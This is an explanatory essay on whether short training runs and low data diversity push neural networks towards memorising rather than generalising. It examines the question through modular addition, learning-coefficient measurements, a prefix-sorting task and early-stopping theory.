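# Short training and low data diversity as stand-ins for low complexity, and when they make neural networks memorise

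## The claim and the terms it depends on

A neural network can fit its training data by storing the individual examples or by learning a rule that also holds for examples outside the data. Which of these happens depends on the size of the network, the length of training and the variety of the data, but researchers disagree about whether increasing some of these makes storing the examples more or less likely. One informal claim is that a short training run and a data set with little variety act much like a small network, because each keeps complexity low, and that low complexity favours storing the examples.

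The claim comes from a comment by Dmitry Vaintrob, who works on interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. A reader of his post *Dmitry's Koan*, published on the forum LessWrong in January 2025, had asked what would follow from choosing different measures of complexity. Vaintrob replied that if low complexity comes from "low parameter count/depth or low training time", the network ends up with simpler, "more memorization-y" circuits. A circuit is a part of a trained network that carries out one identifiable piece of the computation. He added in parentheses that low training time "often behaves similarly to low data diversity".

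Vaintrob offered this in a comment thread as a "cartoon" and said he would return to it in a later series, so it would be unfair to hold it to the standard of a theorem. His only support was a brief reference to work on grokking and leap complexity, which leads people to expect that solutions found later in training will generalise better. In grokking, a network performs well on new examples only long after it has fitted its training examples. Leap complexity is a theory of why a network takes much longer to learn some terms of a polynomial than others.

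It did have a practical purpose, though. Vaintrob argues in the post that researchers can interpret a network only at some chosen level of precision, and should therefore weaken it on purpose until little remains except the behaviour they want to study. His preferred method is tempering, which adds noise to the network so that circuits carrying a lot of information for little gain in performance drop out, starting with memorised examples. If the claim in the comment is right, small networks and short training do the opposite and remove what is general before what is memorised. A researcher could then combine them with tempering to remove the behaviour on either side of a band of interest, but would remove the wrong circuits if they had the direction of the effect wrong.

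### Parameters, loss and training time

A neural network is a long formula containing adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It passes an input through a series of layers and outputs a probability for each possible answer. The number of layers is the network's depth. *Can LLMs learn from a single example?* (2023), a fast.ai article, describes a network that sorts images by breed. The network gives every breed roughly the same probability when its confidence is low, and gives one breed a probability close to 1 when its confidence is high.

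The loss measures how wrong these probabilities are. The usual loss on one example is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network assigned to the correct answer. With 113 possible answers, giving each the same probability means *p* = 1/113 and a loss of about 4.73. The loss falls to 0.01 if the network is confident in the correct answer (*p* = 0.99), and rises to 9.2 if it is so confident in a wrong answer that *p* is only 0.0001.

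At each step of training, the computer calculates the average loss on a batch of examples and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces it. An epoch is one pass through all the training data. With 4,000 training examples and batches of 100, an epoch takes 40 steps. The researcher measures how the network does on new inputs with test data, which are examples not used in training.

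"Training time" can mean steps or epochs, and the choice matters when the data set changes size. With batches of 100, a run of 4,000 steps makes 100 passes over 4,000 examples but only about 31 over 12,769. Two experiments can therefore both hold training time fixed and still differ threefold in how often the network is trained on each example.

### Storing sums and computing them

Researchers have done much of the relevant work on addition modulo 113. The inputs are two whole numbers from 0 to 112, and the answer is the remainder when their sum is divided by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. A network might train on 4,000 of them, with the other 8,769 kept for testing.

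A memorising solution fits the training data by storing individual examples, and it does not carry over to new ones. Here it amounts to a lookup table with 4,000 entries, which gets every training sum right but scores no better than chance, less than 1 per cent, on the test sums. A generalising solution uses a rule that also holds for new examples. One such rule places the numbers at even intervals around a circle and adds by turning, so that starting at 100 and turning 50 places leads past zero to 37. Networks that master the task do something close to this with sines and cosines. The table and the circle give identical answers on the training sums, so telling them apart requires the test sums.

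Vaintrob uses the same definition in a follow-up post, *The generalization phase diagram*, and compares a memorising network to a child who knows the multiplication table by heart but cannot multiply any other numbers. He also complains that machine learning research hardly takes any other notion of memorisation seriously, although memorisation comes in degrees. His example is French verbs. Most follow a regular pattern, so anyone who knows the endings of *parler* can conjugate thousands of others, but irregular verbs such as *aller* have forms that a learner has to remember. A circuit for *je vais* is much closer to a stored item than a circuit for the regular endings, which is a rule.

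Test data do not reveal this difference. Any French text of reasonable size contains the common irregular verbs, so they appear in both the training and test data, and a network that has stored *je vais* does better on both. In *Dmitry's Koan*, Vaintrob describes a line of obscure fan fiction that its admirers have copied a few dozen times across the internet. Some copies end up in the training data and some in the test data, so a circuit that stores the line technically counts as generalising.

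Real language models show some evidence of such gradations. Goodfire's *Understanding memorization via loss curvature* measures how sharply the loss curves as the weights move in different directions. The researchers used this measure to separate directions that mainly support memorisation from directions that mainly support general computation. By editing the weights, they could reduce memorisation while preserving reasoning. They describe the result as a spectrum of capabilities.

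The boundary stays sharp in modular addition because no training sum appears among the test sums, but it blurs in language, where good test performance can overstate how much of what a network has learned is a rule. A network trained on many tasks can also store whole tasks rather than single examples, and then fail on a new task just as the lookup table fails on a new sum.

### Diversity, quantity and repetition

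"Low data diversity" needs similar care. Diversity is how many different examples, tasks, templates or structures the training data contain. Quantity is how many items the network processes during training, counting every repeat. If a run uses *D* distinct examples and shows each of them *R* times, the quantity is *T* = *D* × *R*. Four ways of training on sums modulo 113 show how the three can vary:

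| Run | Distinct sums (*D*) | Showings of each (*R*) | Total processed (*T*) | First number in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,170 | 1 | 10,170 | anything from 0 to 112 |
| B | 1,017 | 10 | 10,170 | anything from 0 to 112 |
| C | 1,017 | 10 | 10,170 | only 0 to 8 |
| D | 1,017 | 1 | 1,017 | anything from 0 to 112 |

Runs A, B and C train for equally long and on the same number of examples, counting repeats. Run B has a tenth as many distinct examples as A and repeats them to make up the difference. Run C matches B in every count but is less varied, because its sums come from a narrow strip of the addition table where the first number is never above 8. Reporting only the number of examples would not reveal this difference in variety.

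Run D is run A stopped after a tenth of its length. When every example is fresh, short training and low diversity are the same thing, because a network that stops early has seen fewer different examples. This is the most favourable reading of Vaintrob's parenthesis. Once examples repeat, shortening a run on the same data lowers *R*, so the network meets each example less often, whereas using fewer distinct examples in a run of the same length raises *R*. Runs B and D have equally few distinct sums, but the network in B gets ten times as many chances to store each one, and it is far from obvious that the two runs will produce the same result.

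Repetition is not always harmful either. In *Emergent properties with repeated examples* (2024), networks trained for a fixed number of steps on three mathematical problems, including modular multiplication, did better on smaller sets of repeated examples (B) than on larger sets seen once (A).

Vaintrob had met this distinction before, in *Grokking, memorization, and generalization*, a 2023 dialogue he took part in. The dialogue raises the question of why grokking happens both as a function of training time and as a function of the number of samples. The claim in the comment depends on the two giving similar results.

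### What "complexity" can mean

Complexity is the hardest of these terms to define because it can refer to at least three different quantities, and limiting one does not necessarily limit the others.

The simplest sense of complexity is how much the network could store. Vaintrob's posts mostly use the number of parameters to measure this. A more direct measure is capacity, the most information a network can store, which researchers estimate in bits by training it on random labels that no rule can predict. Parameter count and depth are fixed before training starts, so training time and the choice of data don't change them.

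Complexity can also be measured by what a network can fit with the training it gets. After ten training steps, a network with a billion parameters is still close to its random starting point, however much it could hold in principle. Effective model complexity is a measure of this kind. It is the largest number of examples that a whole training procedure can fit almost perfectly, and the length of training is part of the procedure. If short training limits complexity at all, it does so most clearly in this sense.

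Description length is the length in bits of the solution the network has learned. Storing one sum modulo 113 on its own takes three numbers below 113, or about 20 bits, and a table of 4,000 such sums takes about 82,000 bits. The rule can be written in Python as (a+b)%113, which is nine characters, or 72 bits at eight bits per character. A network cannot run Python and has to build the rule out of weights, which takes many more bits. Unlike the table, however, the rule does not get longer as sums are added to the training data.

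In *The memorization generalization spectrum and learning*, Vaintrob replaces the length of the shortest program that does a task with the probability that a random program does it. If success depends on getting *n* particular bits right, that probability is about 2⁻ⁿ, and its negative base-2 logarithm is about *n*. Vaintrob prefers the probability as a model of what training tends to find, and notes that the two measures agree in many simple cases.

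These quantities often diverge in practice. A very large network that trains for a long time has high capacity and high reach, but it may learn a solution with a low description length. Calling that network "complex" or "simple" is ambiguous unless the quantity is specified, and it isn't in the original comment. Parameter count and depth concern what the network could hold, training time concerns what it can reach, and "simpler" circuits concern the description length of what it has learned.

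### The premises and the opposite expectation

Written out, the claim rests on three premises:

1. Short training limits complexity. A network that has made few updates can contain only simple circuits.
2. Low data diversity acts in the same way as short training.
3. Limited complexity favours memorising solutions over generalising ones.

Vaintrob qualified the link between short training and simple circuits. In *Memorization-generalization in practice* he writes that circuits which appear earlier in training have lower complexity "in a simplified picture", but that the real correspondence is "messier". In *The memorization generalization spectrum and learning* he describes a consistent preference for smaller circuits during learning, but concedes in a footnote that if this were literally true, networks with spare parameters would memorise all their data and never grok. Some of these networks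 do grok, so the preference can hold only as a tendency.

He said that low diversity is "often" like short training, but gave no argument for this. The reader he was answering had instead suggested that varying network size and varying the amount of data would lead to distinct notions of generalisation. On this view, memorising means modelling the rare or unimportant parts of the data when network size varies, whereas it means modelling fine details and exceptions anywhere in the data when the amount of data varies.

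The premise that low complexity favours memorising is the most contentious, because it contradicts a much older and more widespread expectation that simple solutions generalise better. That expectation is common in singular learning theory, the branch of statistics from which Vaintrob took tempering. Researchers there measure a network's complexity by the shape of the loss around its weights, and consider parameter count a poor measure for neural networks. In an exchange with Hoogland, who works in the field, a commenter summarised its papers as claiming that training tends towards simpler models and that "simpler models generalize better". Hoogland replied that the existing work concerns generalisation to new examples of the same kind as the training data. Modular addition involves the same kind of generalisation.

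Vaintrob's own posts contain good arguments for the opposite expectation. He imagines a programmer in 1985 writing a French-language program with very little memory. If there is room for only one kind of subroutine, the programmer should keep the one for regular verbs and drop those for irregular verbs, so a tight memory limit favours the general rule. *Dmitry's Koan* makes a similar argument about networks. A typical network for recognising handwritten digits may use no more than 10 per cent of its parameters, which leaves the rest free to memorise confusing examples. A smaller network would have fewer spare parameters, so memorisation should suffer first. Vaintrob adds that the spare parameters may not fill up in practice, because networks tend to be undertrained. On this account short training hinders memorisation, whereas according to the comment under the same post it causes it.

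Memorising and generalising need not exclude each other either. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning*, an essay on the history of the question, opens with the question of whether there is a fundamental trade-off between them. In *Efficiency spectra and bucket of circuits cartoons*, Vaintrob draws a network for modular addition that stores some of the sums and also contains several circuits for the rule. In such a network, to "favour" memorising can mean only that stored examples account for more of what it does.

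Much of the disagreement is about what a network can still learn under the limit. A network that must fit all 4,000 training sums with a short description has to learn the rule, because the table is far too long. But storing one sum takes only 20 bits, less than even the nine characters of Python that express the rule. If the limit is too tight for the network to build the rule, it can still store a few sums, and it will learn nothing else. The claim depends on short training and low diversity imposing this second kind of limit.

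## Why a limit on complexity can favour memorising

Vaintrob's case for the third premise treats a network as a collection of circuits, each with a cost and a gain. The cost is the circuit's description length in bits, and the gain is how much better the network performs with the circuit than without it. The gain divided by the cost is the circuit's efficiency, or how much performance it adds per bit. (Some researchers use the size of the weights as the cost instead.)

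Suppose a network trains on 30 per cent of the sums modulo 113, or about 3,831 sums. The network is given the two inputs, so it only has to store the answer to each sum. With 113 possible answers, that takes log₂ 113, or about 6.8 bits. The earlier figure of 20 bits per sum included the inputs. Storing one more correct answer raises accuracy on the training data by 1/3,831, or 0.026 percentage points.

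The number of bits the rule needs depends on the network, but 5,000 serves as an illustration. The rule gets every sum right, a gain of 100 percentage points. It needs about 730 times as many bits as one stored answer but improves accuracy 3,831 times as much, so it gains about five times as much accuracy per bit.

### First learned and first lost

A circuit that stores the answer is simpler but less efficient than one that implements the rule, so the effect of a limit depends heavily on whether it acts on complexity or efficiency. Vaintrob thinks training mostly favours simpler circuits, whereas tempering favours more efficient ones.

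Training starts from random weights, where low-complexity circuits are much easier to find. A random setting of the weights contains a circuit of *c* bits with probability about 2⁻ᶜ. That is 1 in 113 for one stored answer, but 1 in 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ for a rule of 5,000 bits, which no random search would ever find. Gradient descent is much better than random search and does find the rule, but in *The memorization generalization spectrum and learning* Vaintrob still describes learning as moving from low-complexity circuits to higher-complexity ones "with less regard for efficiency".

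Tempering starts from the trained network instead. The usual algorithm, Langevin sampling, combines ordinary gradient steps with random nudges to the weights, whose size is set by the temperature, *T*. Very roughly, a circuit survives if its efficiency, meaning its gain per bit, exceeds *T*. In the example above, a stored answer adds about 0.004 percentage points per bit and the rule adds 0.02. Setting *T* to 0.01 would therefore remove all 3,831 stored answers and keep the rule.

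On this picture, the network learns memorising circuits first and also loses them first under noise. Vaintrob reports seeing this order in modular addition, in experiments with the researcher Nina Panickssery. For this reason, he advises against using early training checkpoints to isolate a network's general behaviour. In *Dmitry's Koan* he writes that checkpoints often accumulate less general behaviours before the network learns to generalise.

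The cutoff is much less sharp in practice. Vaintrob concedes in the comments on that post that inefficient circuits fade gradually as the temperature rises. In physics, the temperatures at which different forces matter are orders of magnitude apart, and he doubts that the circuits in a neural network are as clearly separated.

### The learning coefficient

Counting the bits in a circuit directly is rarely possible, but singular learning theory provides an indirect measure. If we sample weights at random near those of a trained network, some fraction of the samples will have a loss within *ε* of the trained network's. This fraction shrinks as *ε* does, and how fast it shrinks shows how precisely the weights must be set for the solution to work.

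Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, give the standard definition. For small *ε*, the volume of low-loss weights is approximately

V(*ε*) ≈ *c* · *ε*^λ · (−ln *ε*)^(*m*−1)

where *c* is a constant and *m* is a whole number that affects only the slowly changing logarithm. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient.

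Ignoring the logarithm, the volume shrinks by a factor of 2^λ each time *ε* halves. Locating a region half as large takes one more bit of information, so λ is the number of extra bits it takes to halve the error. Vaintrob therefore treats the learning coefficient as the inverse of efficiency, because a network with a low coefficient gets a lot of accuracy from each bit.

In an ordinary statistical model with *d* parameters, all of which matter, the loss around the best setting looks like a bowl in *d* dimensions, and λ equals *d*/2. With 100 parameters, λ is 50. If the weights could move along 60 of those directions without changing the loss, the remaining 40 would give a λ of 20, even though the model still had 100 parameters. Neural networks have many such flat directions, which is why researchers in this field distrust parameter counts.

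The coefficient, λ, also lets Cullen and colleagues rank solutions that fit the data equally well. With *n* training examples, a solution's score is *n* times its loss plus λ ln *n*, and lower scores are better. If a memorising and a generalising solution have the same loss, their scores differ by the difference in λ multiplied by ln *n*. They describe grokking as a move from a memorising solution with a high coefficient to a generalising solution with a lower one. They treat the timing of this move as a separate question, because it depends on the optimiser. A network can stay at the memorising solution for a long time even though that solution has the worse score.

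#### Measurements on modular addition

Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023), in *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, tested these ideas at a two-day hackathon. They trained networks to add modulo various primes *p* and estimated the learning coefficient by Langevin sampling. To see what pure memorisation looks like, they also trained networks of the same design on a random operation, which has no rule to learn.

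In the circuit picture, a stored sum adds a roughly fixed amount of complexity and corrects about one answer in *p*², so the ratio of its complexity to its gain should grow as *p*². A circuit for the rule adds complexity proportional to *p* but helps with every sum, so its ratio should grow only as *p*.

The measurements had this shape. For networks that had learned to add, the estimate rose in a nearly straight line, at about 8*p*. The theoretical minimum was 4*p*, and Panickssery and Vaintrob suggest that their networks were using at least two circuits for the rule. For the random operation, the estimate was close to 0.8*p*² plus a constant, where 0.8 is the fraction of the table they trained on. In other words, the coefficient tracked the number of stored answers. (They define the coefficient with an exponent of half its value, so their figures may differ by a factor of two from those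 in other papers. The comparison between the two kinds of network is unaffected.)

At *p* = 25, the two formulas give 200 for the rule and 500 for the stored table. They cross at about *p* = 10, and below that the table would be the simpler solution. This is an extrapolation, because the smallest prime in the experiment was 23. The quadratic fit also held only up to *p* = 25, because beyond that the networks were too small to memorise the table properly.

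Two further results make it more likely that the estimate reflects the solution and not just the size of the network. Larger networks had slightly higher coefficients, but the coefficients grew much less than in proportion to network size. Networks trained at *p* = 53 contained from four to seven separate circuits for the rule, yet their coefficients were within about 10 per cent of each other. Estimates taken during training also seemed to follow the shift from memorising to generalising, but they are weaker evidence because the method assumes a network that has settled at a minimum and the results depended heavily on the settings.

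Vaintrob has since become more critical of the theory. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* he argues that the theory's predictions are exact only when the amount of data is enormous compared with the number of parameters, and that even a tiny imperfection in the network's solution can remove the flat directions they depend on. He still thinks the modular addition experiments show that the estimate tracks description length, which is all the argument about circuits needs, but he doesn't think they confirm singular learning theory.

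In a larger study, *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) trained 500 networks to add modulo 53 on 40 per cent of the pairs, or about 1,124 sums. Only 168 of them grokked. Lakkapragada estimated the coefficient of each of these before and after the transition, to test whether the time to grok depends exponentially on the change in the theory's score. The points sloped in the expected direction, but the fit was weak. The study was about the timing of grokking, so it does little to show whether the coefficient reliably falls when a network generalises.

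Lakkapragada also mentions an unpublished comparison on a different task, fitting a sine-like curve. A wide network meant to memorise had a lower coefficient than a compact model built to generalise, because the wide network had so many flat directions. Panickssery and Vaintrob compared networks of the same design, so their result may not hold between different designs.

### How the size of the data set decides which rules are worth learning

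The discussion so far has assumed one rule and one kind of stored item, but most tasks contain regularities of many sizes. Vaintrob invented the prefix-sorting task to show what happens in such cases. The network receives a string of ten letters and must output 1 if the string begins with any prefix on a secret list, and 0 otherwise. The list contains prefixes of every length from one to ten, and no prefix on it begins with another.

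With an alphabet of 100 letters, the first few lengths look like this:

| Prefix length | Prefixes on the list | Strings that one prefix covers | Strings that all of them cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 in 100 | 1% |
| 2 | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 3 | 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1% |
| 4 | 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1% |

A program that always outputs 0 has almost no complexity and is wrong on 10 per cent of strings. Adding the one-letter prefix takes a single entry and reduces the error to 9 per cent. The next percentage point takes 100 entries, the one after that 10,000, and the last one 10¹⁸. All of these entries are stored items in a sense, but the one-letter prefix applies to 10¹⁸ strings and a ten-letter prefix applies to only one. The entries therefore vary in efficiency, with no clear line in this task between rules and exceptions.

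This assumes that the network can be scored on every possible string. In practice it has *D* training examples, and *The generalization phase diagram* points out that the network can then always use a circuit that stores a single example. This circuit's gain is 1/*D*, and its complexity is small and roughly fixed. Ignoring modest differences in complexity, any circuit with an efficiency below 1/*D* is worth less than storing one example.

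Suppose the number of training examples, *D*, is one million. Storing one example improves the fit to the training data by one part in a million. A three-letter prefix also covers one string in a million, so learning it is about as good as storing an example. A four-letter prefix covers one string in 100 million and will usually not occur in the training data at all. If it does, it will almost always occur only once, and the network could gain as much by storing that one string. Rules about prefixes of four letters or more are therefore no use for fitting these data, even though they are true. With only 10,000 examples, the same applies to prefixes of three letters or more.

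Low diversity can therefore lead to memorising regardless of training time. Fewer distinct examples raise the threshold of 1/*D*, so more rules fall below it. Repeating examples does not change the threshold, because *D* counts only distinct ones. The prefix task is artificial, and Vaintrob expects the number of exceptions to grow differently in real text as the required accuracy rises. However, the threshold does not depend on how many prefixes have each length.

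### The length of a table and the length of a rule

The same threshold appears when one compares the total length of the two solutions to modular addition. A table of *n* answers, each one of *V* possible labels, takes *n* log₂ *V* bits. This is the number of bits in the answers themselves, so as DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, note, a lookup table achieves no compression. A rule takes a fixed number of bits, *R*. The table is shorter only when

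*n* < *R* / log₂ *V*.

With *V* = 113 and *R* = 5,000, the table and the rule are equally long at about 733 examples. With fewer examples, storing the answers is both the shorter and the more efficient way to fit the data, so a preference for simplicity in either sense leads to memorising. At 30 per cent of all pairs, the table needs about 26,100 bits, over five times as many as the rule.

The crossing point is proportional to *R*, whose value here is only an assumption. If the rule took 20,000 bits, the crossing would be at about 2,930 examples, still fewer than the 3,831 in the training set. The table would be the shorter solution only if the rule took more than 26,100 bits.

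DeMoss and colleagues found evidence in real networks that the rule is shorter with this amount of data. They trained small transformers, the type of network used for language models, on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113. The training data held 20 per cent of the pairs for addition and multiplication, and 30 per cent for the other two. At intervals, they simplified each network's weights as far as they could without changing its loss by more than a set amount, then compressed the result with an ordinary file compressor. The compressed size is an upper limit on the description length.

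The networks' compressed size rose as they memorised and fell as they generalised. The fall happened only in networks trained with regularisation, meaning penalties or noise that discourage complicated weights. Networks trained without it stayed at a large compressed size and never generalised. So the rule was a shorter solution than memorising, but the networks learned it only when regularisation pushed them towards short solutions.

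These results also show that networks don't simply become more complex as they train. If a network learns the simplest circuits first, its total complexity rises with every answer it stores, and by the time it has stored them all, its solution is much more complex than the rule. The simplest complete solution uses the rule, even though the rule needs a more complex circuit than any single stored answer.

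### A limit on the whole network

Whether a limit on complexity favours memorising now depends on how tight the limit is. Suppose a network has a fixed budget of bits and 3,831 sums to learn, with the rule still costing 5,000 bits:

| Budget in bits | Sums it could store | Could it hold the rule? | Best way to fit the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 440 (11%) | no | store a few sums |
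| 10,000 | 1,466 (38%) | yes | use the rule |
| 30,000 | all | yes | either |

If the limit is between 5,000 and 26,100 bits, only the rule can fit all the data, which is the opposite of the third premise. Memorising everything is possible only when the limit is looser.

This middle range disappears when the data set has fewer than 733 sums. Any budget large enough for the rule is then also large enough for the table, so no limit on the total forces the network to use the rule.

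Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, ran an experiment close to this calculation. They trained small two-layer transformers of varying width on division modulo a prime, using half of all pairs. In tests on random labels, these networks could store about 0.785 bits per parameter. For division modulo 113, the answers to the 6,328 training examples take up about 43,300 bits, so a network should need roughly 55,000 parameters to store them.

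The smallest networks did poorly on both the training and the test data. As size increased, the first networks to master both had slightly fewer parameters than the table would have required, so they must have learned a more compact solution. Somewhat larger networks had enough capacity for the whole table but still generalised without a delay. Only networks larger than these consistently memorised first and generalised later.

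This is hard to reconcile with the claim that a low parameter count leads to memorising. Among the networks that could learn the task, the smaller ones learned the rule directly, while the larger ones memorised the answers first. The claim might still describe the very smallest networks, which may have memorised a few answers and learned nothing else. But their low training accuracy means they did not memorise many, and Song and Ye did not examine what they had learned.

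Some networks had room to store the table but did not, so capacity alone does not explain the result either. Song and Ye attribute this to the speed of memorising. They timed how long each network took to fit random labels, and found that this depended almost entirely on the fraction of its capacity that the labels filled. According to their fitted curve, a network takes about 37 passes through the data if the labels fill a tenth of its capacity, and about 3,100 if they fill half. A small network therefore memorises so slowly that it finds the rule first. Across ten primes, the network size at which memorising became faster than generalising correlated closely with the size at which networks began to memorise first, although the predicted sizes were typically about 48 per cent too high.

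Their results for larger primes also fit the comparison between table and rule. The table grows quickly with the prime, and at 193, 197 and 199 no network size they tried memorised first in all ten runs. Larger primes bring more distinct training examples, so this is also some evidence that greater diversity makes memorising less likely. But the size of the table and the number of possible answers grow too, and the experiment does not separate the effects of the three.

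### A limit on each circuit

The premise does hold if the limit applies to each circuit rather than to the whole network. Suppose no circuit can exceed 1,000 bits, but the network can have any number of circuits. It can then store all 3,831 answers at 6.8 bits each, for a total of 26,100 bits. The rule would take only 5,000 bits, but the network can't build it because all of those bits would have to be in one circuit.

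Vaintrob's argument depends on this reading. Low complexity favours memorising if it means that the network can build only small circuits, if the total budget is too small for the rule, or if there are so few examples that a table of them is shorter than the rule. It does not favour memorising when the network has room for the rule and has to fit more data than it could store.

Parameter count and training time may limit complexity in different ways, although the original comment names them together. A limit on parameters restricts total complexity, and Song and Ye's experiment suggests that a moderate limit of this kind favours the rule. A short training run more plausibly restricts the size of each circuit, because few updates give the network little chance to build anything that requires many weights to change together. Depth is a third kind of limit, because a network with too few layers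 may be unable to carry out a rule that needs several steps in sequence, however many parameters each layer has.

The argument about circuit size assumes that a network can be divided into separate circuits. Vaintrob acknowledges in *The generalization phase diagram* that this division breaks down even in very simple cases. Some circuits work in sequence, so that one is useless without the other, and the gain from each then has no clear meaning. Under the limit above, a network can build a rule from five parts that take 1,000 bits each if every part helps a little by itself, but not if the parts help only when all five are present.

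Modular addition is one of the cases that best fit this picture. Each of a network's circuits for the rule makes its own prediction, and the network adds these together. The circuits all have the same complexity, and Vaintrob reports that they appear at about the same time in training, often after most of the memorising circuits, as one would expect if complexity determined the order. Even here the gains are not quite additive, since Panickssery and Vaintrob found that a network with several circuits tends to have a much lower loss than they would predict by combining the contributions of each.

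### Short rules that training cannot find

A more serious difficulty is that training can fail to find a rule even when the rule is short and efficient. The standard example is parity. The input is a string of, for example, 100 zeros and ones, and the correct output is whether the number of ones at certain secret positions is odd or even. The rule takes 100 bits to write down, one for each position to show whether it counts. A table of the answers to 10,000 training examples, at one bit each, would be 100 times as long.

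This rule is very hard to learn through training because a partly correct version is no better than guessing. A network that has 49 of the 50 secret positions right and misses the last will answer correctly on exactly half of all strings. Gradient descent follows small improvements, and there are none until every position is right. Vaintrob notes that no training method of this type can learn the general problem in a reasonable amount of time.

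Each stored answer lowers the loss on its own, so a network trained on parity can memorise its training data and make no progress on the rule. Attributing this to a limit on complexity would be misleading, because at 100 bits the rule is shorter than many circuits that networks learn easily, and a larger network or a moderately longer run would not change the outcome.

Milder versions of the problem occur in the polynomials that researchers use to study leap complexity. Vaintrob gives the example of polynomials whose terms match in complexity and in how much they improve the network's predictions, so they are identical in the circuit picture. A network still learns a polynomial much faster if each of its complicated terms extends a simpler one that the network has already learned. The time a rule takes to learn therefore depends on both its length in bits and whether there are useful intermediate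 steps.

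## Training time as a limit on complexity

How long a rule takes to learn matters because the claim's first premise is that a short training run can produce only simple circuits. Since at least the late 1980s, machine learning researchers have used early stopping, which means ending a run before the network has fully fitted its training data. They usually do this to prevent memorising, whereas Vaintrob expects a short run to favour it.

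### What a training procedure can fit

*A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) defines the effective capacity of a learning algorithm as the set of functions it can reach when trained on at least one data set. The algorithm includes the training procedure, such as 100 epochs with a given step size, so training for longer raises effective capacity, as does adding units to the network.

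Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, gave the formal definition of effective model complexity, which is a single number instead of a set. Let *T* be a training procedure and *S* a random sample of *n* labelled examples. The effective model complexity of *T* is

EMC(*T*) = max { *n* : the average of Error_S(*T*(*S*)) is at most *ε* }

where Error_S is the fraction of the sample that the trained network gets wrong, and the average runs over many random samples of size *n*. They set *ε*, the share of errors they allow, to 0.1 and conceded that they had no principled way to choose it.

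Suppose that after 10 epochs a network correctly classifies 95 per cent of its training images when trained on 1,000, but only 70 per cent when trained on 10,000. The effective model complexity of this procedure is between 1,000 and 10,000. If the same network can fit all 10,000 images in 100 epochs, the longer procedure has a complexity of at least 10,000. A wider network might fit them in the original 10 epochs. In this sense, longer training and a larger network can both raise effective model complexity, and the first premise is true of any procedure whose training error keeps falling.

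But effective model complexity does not measure memorising, because it depends on the real labels. A training procedure that reliably finds the rule for addition modulo 113 can fit any number of sums, so its effective model complexity has no upper limit, even though the rule has a short description. When longer training raises this measure, the network may have stored more examples or found a rule that covers them.

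### Early stopping in linear regression

In linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of input features, one can calculate exactly what a short training run leaves out. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) compares early stopping with ridge regression, which penalises large weights and so fits the training data less closely than it otherwise would.

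With a suitable choice of coordinates, the problem splits into separate directions, each with its own weight *b*. The strength *s* of a direction is the average squared size of the inputs along it, so a direction is strong if many examples have large values there. Let *b*\* be the weight that fits the training data best. If training starts from *b* = 0 and takes very small steps, the weight changes at the rate

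d*b*/d*t* = *s*(*b*\* − *b*)

where *t* is the number of steps multiplied by their size. The gap between *b* and *b*\* shrinks exponentially at the rate *s*, which gives

*b*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*ts*)) *b*\*

Ridge regression instead minimises *s*(*b*\* − *b*)² + *λb*², where *λ* sets the size of the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives *s*(*b*\* − *b*) = *λb*, so the weight reaches the fraction *s*/(*s* + *λ*) of *b*\*. The two methods behave similarly if *λ* = 1/*t*:

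| Time *t* | Strength *s* | Fraction fitted by time *t*, 1 − e^(−*ts*) | Fraction fitted with the penalty, *s*/(*s* + 1/*t*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.99995 | 0.909 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.095 | 0.091 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.99995 | 0.909 |

At *t* = 10, training has fitted almost all of the strong direction and less than a tenth of the weak one, which takes 100 times as long to reach the same fraction. In any direction, the fraction fitted by the stopped run differs from that of the corresponding ridge regression by at most about 0.2. Ali and colleagues proved that the expected error of the stopped run is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression at every *t*. However, no choice of *λ* makes the fractions equal in all directions.

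Training a model for less time can have a similar effect to making it smaller, as the sum of the fitted fractions shows. A model with 10 directions of strength 1 and 1,000 of strength 0.01 always has 1,010 parameters. At *t* = 10, its fitted fractions add up to about 105, as if it had only 105 parameters. By *t* = 1,000, they add up to about 1,010.

The same formula indicates what a short run would memorise. A feature that is 1 in one training example and 0 in all the others has a strength of 1/*n*. With 50,000 examples, training needs *t* = 50,000 to fit 63 per cent of it. A feature present in a tenth of the examples is fitted to the same degree by *t* = 10. So a short run in linear regression learns features that many examples share but not those unique to one example. It also misses any general pattern that lies along a weak direction, and Vaintrob's claim could still apply to such patterns.

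### Shared patterns before noise

Arpit and colleagues found the same order in neural networks. They took MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes, and replaced between 20 and 80 per cent of the labels with random ones. A network can fit random labels only by memorising them. When they trained networks on this data, accuracy on new images peaked while the networks were still getting many training images wrong, then declined as they fitted the random labels.

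They also estimated the complexity of the learned function by counting the images for which an almost invisible change to the pixels changed the network's answer. This count rose steeply as the network went from learning the real patterns to fitting the noise.

The time a network needs to fit its training set also supports this view. Arpit and colleagues counted the epochs it took to reach 100 per cent accuracy on the training set. Training always took more epochs with fewer units or more examples, but the increase was much larger when they had replaced some of the images with random noise. A network can fit a new photograph of a frog partly by using what it learned from other frog photographs, whereas it has to store each noise image separately. A larger data set also means more steps per epoch, so the total number of training steps increases by a larger factor than the number of epochs.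 Song and Ye's later timings on random labels, described above, are consistent with this explanation.

Arpit and colleagues acknowledge that networks can fit pure noise without needing substantially longer than they need for real data. A training run may therefore have to be very short to prevent much memorising.

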